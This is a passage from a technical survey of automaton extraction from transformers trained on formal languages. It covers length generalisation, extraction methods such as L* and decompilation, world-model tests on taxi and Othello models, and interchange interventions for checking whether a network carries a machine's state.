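| Length modulo 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 | 0.334 |
| Length modulo 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 | 0.167 |
| Parity | 0.982 | 0.591 | 0.455 | 0.334 |

The hypothesis predicts the results at length 100 well, apart from D_1 and D_2, whose scores are barely informative because almost every position is in the garbage state. It does less well at length 1,000, where the models for First and G_3 also fail. Dilution of attention probably explains much of this. In First, only one of the 1,000 symbols matters, and in G_3 usually only the last few do. By contrast, a random string for Ones contains about 500 zeros, which together keep a large share of the attention. The rotary position encodings may also work less well at distances that didn't occur in training.

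### Errors that random strings miss

Adriaensen and Maene found errors on strings with a 0 followed by many ones, as dilution predicts. The 0 eventually has too little influence for the model to distinguish the string from one made only of ones. This happens from position 54 in their best Ones model and from position 132 in their best First model. The G_2 model fails similarly on a long run of zeros followed by a single 1.

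Random tests missed the error in the Ones model because the strings that expose it are rare. Only about 1 in 18 quadrillion random binary strings begins with a 0 followed by 53 ones. The error in the First model starts beyond position 100, so no test string of length 100 could have revealed it.

The bounded Dyck languages have the same problem in a more serious form. In D_1, both 00 and 11 are reset sequences for the garbage state, so a valid string never contains a reset sequence. The transformer has to track valid strings without one, but random strings give it hardly any practice because almost all of them soon enter the garbage state. On the string 010101..., the D_2 model fails at position 13, well within the training length of 32. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that the many garbage labels in the training data may be responsible.

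The 2025 version of the paper balances the data better by making the string generator more likely to choose the symbol that leads to the state it has visited less often. This exposed errors on D_2 that the earlier F1 scores did not show. The transformers were perfect on the last ten positions of the test strings, but on average they made their first mistake after about 45 of the 101 positions. By the end of a string, the correct state was probably the garbage state again.

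*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* offers a more general way to find difficult strings. Half of its examples belong to the language. The other half are either random strings or valid strings with random edits, all checked to make sure they are invalid. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol, and small numbers of edits are much more likely than large ones. For Ones, these edits would often produce a long string of ones with a single 0, the kind of string that Adriaensen and Maene's model gets wrong.

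One can also use an extracted machine to construct test strings. Take two prefixes that lead to different states, and a long suffix that keeps the two runs in different states throughout. If early symbols have less and less influence on a transformer's output as the string grows, the transformer will eventually give the same answer for both strings.

### What wider studies found

Researchers reported that transformers had trouble learning these languages before anyone extracted machines from them. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained transformers on valid strings with next-symbol labels. Zhang, Wei and Sun, who took some of their test languages from this study, cite it as evidence that transformers do worse than recurrent networks on formal languages. They also cite earlier findings that transformers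 may be unable to learn Tomita 5 and 6.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compared several architectures, and Adriaensen and Maene list it among the studies in which transformers failed to learn Parity. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* objects that the 2022 experiments trained networks to turn one string into another, whereas the hierarchy is about accepting and rejecting strings.

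The objection led to a new benchmark of 18 languages, which compares simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers as recognisers. Its transformers have a causal mask, sinusoidal position encodings and a start marker. The recurrent networks often did better, and they generalised perfectly to longer strings on some languages where no transformer did. Adding a second training task, such as predicting the next symbol, helped only in some cases, which suggests that changing the training task doesn't reliably remove the transformer's disadvantage.

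Huang and colleagues searched more widely for transformers that generalise. For each task, they kept the best model from 108 combinations of depth, number of heads, width, learning rate and dropout rate, so their results are closer to the best that ordinary training achieves than to a typical run. The table lists the languages on which even the best model did not generalise.

| Language | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 symbols | 101–150 symbols |
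|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 88.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 98.9% | 70.5% | 21.6% |
| Tomita 6 | 68.1% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Parity | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% |

The figures for Parity look better than those for Tomita 5 and 6, but the tasks differ. The Parity model gives one answer per string, so guessing would be right half the time, whereas a Tomita string counts as correct only if every label is right.

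### What theory predicts about longer strings

The most successful general prediction uses C-RASP, the dialect of RASP based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program counts how many positions so far have a certain property, then compares sums of such counts. Each comparison gives a yes or no that later counts can use. To recognise First, for example, a program can mark a position if it is the only position so far and holds a 1, then check whether any position has been marked. But C-RASP has no operation for taking remainders, so it cannot recognise Parity.

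*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) developed this account, which predicts that transformers generalise to longer strings on tasks that have a suitable C-RASP program. The theory also allows programs to use local or periodic functions of position, and Huang and colleagues later found many operations of this kind in their decompiled programs. Length modulo q requires periodic functions because its state repeats every q positions.

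Henry and colleagues call this theory highly predictive, but point out that it doesn't give the length or number of training strings required. No computable formula can give a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. Henry and colleagues' own results, from October 2026, give such bounds for transformers with rounded numbers and no position encodings.

The bounds come from comparing a trained transformer with another that gives the correct outputs. Both reduce to machines that never return to a state they have left. These two machines can be combined into one that reads a string and enters a "disagreement" state as soon as the outputs differ. If the combined machine can change state fewer than C times, any disagreement appears on some string of at most C symbols. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on every longer string.

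Training sets contain only a sample of strings, so string length also affects how informative each string is. Unless the combined machine is already in a final state, a random symbol changes its state with probability at least 1/|Σ|. A random string of K symbols therefore takes the machine to a final state with at least the probability of getting C or more successes in K such trials. With a two-symbol alphabet and C = 10, this probability is 1 in 1,024 for strings of 10 symbols and 59% for strings of 20, so doubling the length reduces the bound on the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600.

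Experiments with ordinary transformers showed the same general pattern. In one family of tasks, the transformer had to detect whether every symbol of an alphabet had occurred. Larger alphabets required more and longer training strings, though making the strings longer could greatly reduce the number needed. Henry and colleagues measured accuracy on strings five times as long as those in training and kept only models that made no errors on their training data.

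An experimenter can't yet use the theory to choose a string length, because its constants are far too large. Its guarantee for sampled training data also concerns only the share of random strings with errors, so a transformer could satisfy it and still fail on a 0 followed by 53 ones. Still, the theory suggests that training on fewer but longer strings may make the right machine easier to extract.

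### Results by language

The table shows how well transformers generalise and what three extraction methods returned. For the surrogate method, it gives the agreement between the DFA and the transformer on strings of various lengths.

| Language | Do transformers generalise to longer strings? | L*, Adriaensen and Maene | Surrogate RNN, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* | D-RASP, Huang and colleagues |
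|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | on random strings | target in 3 of 3 runs | 1.00 | program |
| First | usually to 100 symbols, not to 1,000 | target in 2 of 3 | not tested | not tested |
| G_2, G_3 | to 100 symbols; G_3 fails at 1,000 | target in 3 of 3 for each | not tested | not tested |
| D_k | yes, when trained on valid strings | target in 3 of 3 for D_1 and D_2 | 0.99 for D_2, 0.95 for D_4 | program for D_2, D_4 and D_12, not D_3 |
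| Length modulo q | with absolute positions, not with rotary ones | right number of states for q = 2 and 3 | 1.00 for q = 2 | program for q = 2, not q = 4 |
| Parity | no | target in 2 of 3 | 0.996, with the transformer at chance | no program |
| Tomita 5 | no | not tested | 0.76 | no program |
| Tomita 6 | no | not tested | 0.76 | no program |

L* can extract the right machine even when the transformer has not learned the language for strings of every length, as with Length modulo 2 and 3. This is possible because L* needs only very short strings when the labels identify the states. Decompiling is stricter because the program has to match the transformer on strings of up to 150 symbols.

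### Why the studies disagree

Position encodings probably explain most of the disagreement about Length modulo q. All its strings consist of the same symbol, so the network can use only the start marker and the position encodings. Adriaensen and Maene used rotary encodings, and their models failed soon after the training length. Huang and colleagues used a learned vector for each position and started the training strings at random offsets, so training covered every position vector used in the tests. Their perfect scores for q = 2 and q = 4 therefore show generalisation to longer strings, but not to unfamiliar positions. The models also differed in size and training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encodings.

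For the bounded Dyck languages, the choice of training strings matters more. Huang and colleagues trained their models only on valid strings, which never reach the garbage state, and the models tracked nesting depth well beyond the training length. Adriaensen and Maene trained their state-prediction models on many strings that do reach it. Those models learned the garbage state well but failed to track long valid strings. Huang and colleagues had also tried training on a mix of valid and edited strings, but their models still learned shortcuts on the bounded Dyck languages.

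Depth and the amount of training affect whether a transformer learns Parity, even at the lengths it was trained on. Adriaensen and Maene's one-layer models reached an F1 score of only 0.802 on strings of the training length. Zhang, Wei and Sun's encoders trained on about a thousand strings and did no better than chance. Zhang and Li's four-layer models, which also used rotary encodings, tracked the parity of a sequence of shuffles almost perfectly. Most of them trained for at least 74,000 updates on strings of 100 symbols. Their test strings were no longer than their training strings, so this result doesn't contradict the failures on longer strings.

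The length of the test strings also explains the apparent conflict over Tomita 5. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade recovered the correct four-state machine, but they tested it on strings generated by the language model, which were probably about as long as the training strings. Huang and colleagues' best Tomita 5 model would also have looked nearly perfect on such strings, because it failed mainly on longer ones.

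## What does a matching machine show about how the transformer works?

When a transformer and an extracted machine give the same answers, this could support three different claims:

- They agree on the strings that someone has tested.
- They agree on all strings.
- The transformer's internal computation follows the machine's states. Some activation records the state, and the network uses it to work out later answers.

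Extraction gives direct evidence only about the tested strings. Some transformers match a machine on short strings but fail on long ones. Different transformers can also solve the same task in different ways, so even perfect agreement with a machine would reveal little about how a transformer computes its answers.

### How agreement changes with length

The 2024 version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper compares each extracted machine with its transformer at three lengths. The scores appear to be F1 scores, averaged over three transformers per language.

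| Language | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| G_3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Length modulo 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| Length modulo 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| Parity | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

For Length modulo 2, L* returned the correct two-state machine. At length 10, the machine matches the transformers perfectly, but at length 1,000 it does little better than always naming the most common state, which scores 0.334.

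L* missed these failures because its search does not continue from regions of activations that it has already explored. Suppose the regions for Length modulo 2 match the two states. The search tries the empty string, 0 and 00, finds that 00 falls in the same region as the empty string, and stops. In general, it tests a string of n symbols only if the n shorter prefixes of that string, including the empty one, all fell in different regions. L* can therefore find a failure that begins at length 40 only if there are at least 40 different regions along one path.

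The same thing happened with Parity. In the 2025 version of the paper, the Parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 of 101 positions on average, and over the last ten positions they were right only 45.8% of the time. L* still extracted the correct machine in two of three runs, because it needs only five very short strings when given state labels.

If a transformer were known to behave like some DFA with at most m states, testing every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols would show whether an extracted machine with n states matches it on all strings. But m is unknown for an ordinary transformer, and it can be large. One of Adriaensen and Maene's Ones models mislabels a 0 followed by 53 ones. If that is its shortest error, m is at least 54, and there are far too many strings to test.

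### Does the transformer treat equivalent prefixes alike?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the definition of equivalent prefixes into two tests. Both require knowing the true machine, and both count a symbol as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 0.01.

The compression test takes two prefixes that reach the same state. The model generates 30 continuations of the first prefix, and the test checks whether the model also allows every symbol of those continuations after the second. The pair fails if the model disallows even one symbol. L* assumes that two prefixes with matching rows are equivalent, and the test checks this kind of assumption with much longer continuations.

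The distinction test uses pairs of prefixes that reach different states, and the continuations that are valid after the first prefix but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only the first prefix. Precision is the share of continuations the model allows after only the first prefix that are actually valid after only that prefix. In D_3, for example, prefixes at depth one and depth two can both be followed by 0 or 1, but 00 is valid only from depth one.

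A model that is always right about the next symbol must also be right about every longer continuation, but one that is almost always right can still be very wrong about the states. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions but has a distinction recall of zero.

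Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections, and the state is the current intersection together with the destination. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
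|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three transformers have excellent scores in the first two columns, but none does well on compression. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it treated equivalent prefixes differently in half the cases. The same model scored 100% on compression when the continuations had only one symbol.

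The low scores went along with practical failures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, only 6% of the shortest-route model's rides remained valid. The random-walk model still produced valid rides 51% of the time even when they replaced 75% of the turns.

The tests also distinguished between two transformers that play the board game Othello and had looked similar on earlier measures. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4 solved every fully specified logic puzzle about seating three people but scored only 0.21 on compression. The eight language models tested had compression scores from 0.08 to 0.53.

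The compression test fails a pair if even one symbol is disallowed, so a small change in probability around the 0.01 threshold can have the same effect as a completely different set of continuations.

### Later replies and uses

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree, based on the same model's activations. They represented each intersection by the average activation there minus the overall average. Using these vectors, they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

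The researchers also edited the model's activations to change its representation of the taxi's position. The taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the vector for its actual intersection and added the vector for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases. It did so in 8.0% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections, and never without an edit.

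A transformer can get a low compression score even when its activations identify the correct state. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of equivalent prefixes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both prefixes identified the correct shared intersection. The errors came later, on long and unusual continuations, when the signal for the current intersection weakened and those for other intersections interfered with it. Moving the destination further away reduced compression from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still identified the correct intersection after both prefixes in 99.8% of conditions. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the original score from 0.524 to 0.691.

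The compression test therefore correctly shows that the transformer doesn't behave like the true machine on all strings. But a failed pair doesn't show that the network confuses the two prefixes, or that it has no map. For the two models trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence supports the original conclusion, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections.

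The taxi model trained on random walks may also carry a state forward. Erasing the position information at earlier symbols made the current intersection harder to identify, while erasing the earlier moves did not. This suggests that the model updates a running estimate of the taxi's position, unlike Zhang and Li's four-layer models, which seem to recount the symbols each time. The taxi model has 48 layers, which leaves much more room for successive updates.

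*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the taxi data to test a training method that encourages such updates. During training, a small extra network learns to predict the transformer's next final activation from the current one and the next symbol. If this prediction and the next-symbol prediction are both perfect, the final activation must contain everything about the prefix that is needed to predict later symbols. Compression rose from 0.65 with ordinary training to 0.71 with the new method. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller models, it rose from 0.523 to 0.556. The method makes final activations better summaries of the prefix, but the transformer still cannot read them at later steps.

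Zhang and colleagues adapted both tests to their chain-of-thought models, using neuron overlap as the compression score and one minus the overlap as the distinction score. They concluded that the models recover the automaton, but the overlap mainly shows that the neurons express the state.

### The same machine from different mechanisms

Even if a machine matched a transformer on every string, the transformer could still work in many different ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for balanced brackets of two types, nested at most four deep. The "myopic" methods in the title inspect one component at a time, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix.

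Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns usually did not look like a stack. A stack is a list of the brackets that are still open, and keeping one is a natural way to solve the task. If a transformer did this, we might expect a closing position to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

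The patterns also varied widely between training runs. For one prefix, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of transformers trained from 40 different random initialisations was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

Their theory explains why so many patterns work. Suppose the first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. For the second layer to predict optimally at every length, a matched pair of brackets must add nothing to the attention output:

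u(opening bracket) + u(closing bracket) = 0

Here u is a bracket's contribution before layer normalisation. If the contributions of a matched pair did not sum to zero, inserting enough matched pairs would outweigh the last unmatched bracket, which determines what may come next. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which weights every position equally. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate balanced brackets of any length, and models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate. Huang and colleagues' program for D_4 also uses uniform attention.

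The condition is closely related to the compression test, because inserting a balanced string into a prefix does not change the state it reaches. Wen and colleagues penalized the transformer during training when a balanced string at the start changed its later outputs. This improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share an identical matrix. They note that their results are compatible with research that traces how a whole circuit works, and they do not reject interpretability in general. But the results weaken evidence from attention patterns alone, including the patterns that Adriaensen and Maene use to support their account of which symbols matter.

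### Testing a machine by swapping activations

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses a proposed state. The researcher runs the model on a "base" input while fixing some internal variables to the values they would have on a different "source" input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this intervention for causal models in general, but it is easy to apply to an extracted machine.

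Let the base string be a prefix u followed by a suffix v, and let the source be another prefix u' of the same length. One copies an activation from the run on u' into the run on uv, then reads the transformer's output at the end. On the machine's side, one replaces the state after u with the state after u' and continues with v. If γ gives the label of each state, the machine predicts the output

γ(δ̂(δ̂(q_0, u'), v))

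The score, which *PLOT* (2026) calls interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of base and source pairs for which the transformer's output matches this prediction. Swaps between prefixes in the same state are a useful control because they should leave the output unchanged.

An example is Parity with u = 01, u' = 11 and v = 1. The base string 011 has an even number of ones. Replacing the state "odd" after 01 with the state "even" after 11 should change the final answer to "odd". In the idealised transformer that counts ones by averaging, swapping only the entry for the second symbol changes nothing, because that symbol is 1 in both prefixes, so the output remains "even". This transformer labels every string correctly within its range but fails the test, because no single position stores the parity of the prefix.

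The choice of activation is crucial, because the architecture alone determines the result of some swaps.

| Activation swapped | Output read | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole final activation | at the same position | the source's label always appears, because the output layer reads nothing else |
| Final activation | at later positions | nothing ever changes |
| All the prefix's keys and values, in every layer | at later positions | the transformer behaves as if it had read u'v, so this tests only its answers |
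| Middle-layer activations at some positions | at later positions | the output can show whether the network stores the state there and uses it |

Only the last kind of swap can show that the network carries the machine's state. A success would be strong evidence that it does, but a failure is harder to interpret because the state may be spread over other positions or layers.

Most studies that extract automata from transformers have not tested them by swapping activations between states. Adriaensen and Maene did not, and they list causal interventions as future work in the 2024 version of their paper. The TAYSIR teams and Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade learned their machines from outputs, without swaps. Zhang, Wei and Sun fitted a surrogate to the transformer's vectors and compared answers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* swapped activations between clusters but measured the effect only at the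 same position. Huang and colleagues' pruning is also a causal test, but of the connections in a program rather than the states of an automaton.

The most relevant swaps come from studies in which the researchers already knew the states. Zhang and Li's swap below the last layer hardly changed the model's later answers. Beckmann and colleagues came closer to testing a transition. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most at the next step. The correct intersection's vector grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence that the taxi model performs a one-step update, although the test measured activations rather than the model's later answers.

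### When do two explanations count as the same?

Two DFAs are equivalent if they accept the same strings, but this is too loose a standard for explanations of how a network works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a stricter standard, under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The paper that proposed this idea tested it on six algorithms, each hand-coded as a transformer. All six decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each transformer had 100 variants that kept its algorithm but changed its architecture and weights, and every variant was at least 96% accurate.

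Congruity is high when the similarity of activations cannot distinguish the variants of one algorithm from those of another. It was high between variants of the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. All 600 transformers perform the same task, so describing only their answers would miss almost all of these differences.

The measure compares two networks without identifying the algorithm in either, so it can't by itself confirm an extracted machine. According to the paper, a network can also align with a proposed algorithm without implementing it. Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that the transformer works like the machine.

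### What a purely behavioural machine is good for

Finding errors does not require knowing how the transformer works. If a machine predicts that a transformer will mislabel a string, running the transformer on that string shows whether the prediction is right. Bhattamishra and colleagues confirmed nearly all their suspected Parity errors this way, and Adriaensen and Maene's machines revealed missing garbage states, regardless of the mechanism that caused them.

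Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, also searched for errors, but without extracting a machine. They constructed valid sequences of chess moves designed to make a model predict an illegal one. Every model they tested made such errors, although some training methods and datasets made the models much more reliable. A single illegal move proves that a model has not fully learned the rules, even if its activations contain an accurate representation of the board.

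A behavioural machine is less useful for predicting a transformer's errors outside the range in which the two were compared. For example, the two-state machine for Ones does not predict the transformer's error on a 0 followed by many ones. To find that error, Adriaensen and Maene also had to consider how attention weakens as strings grow.
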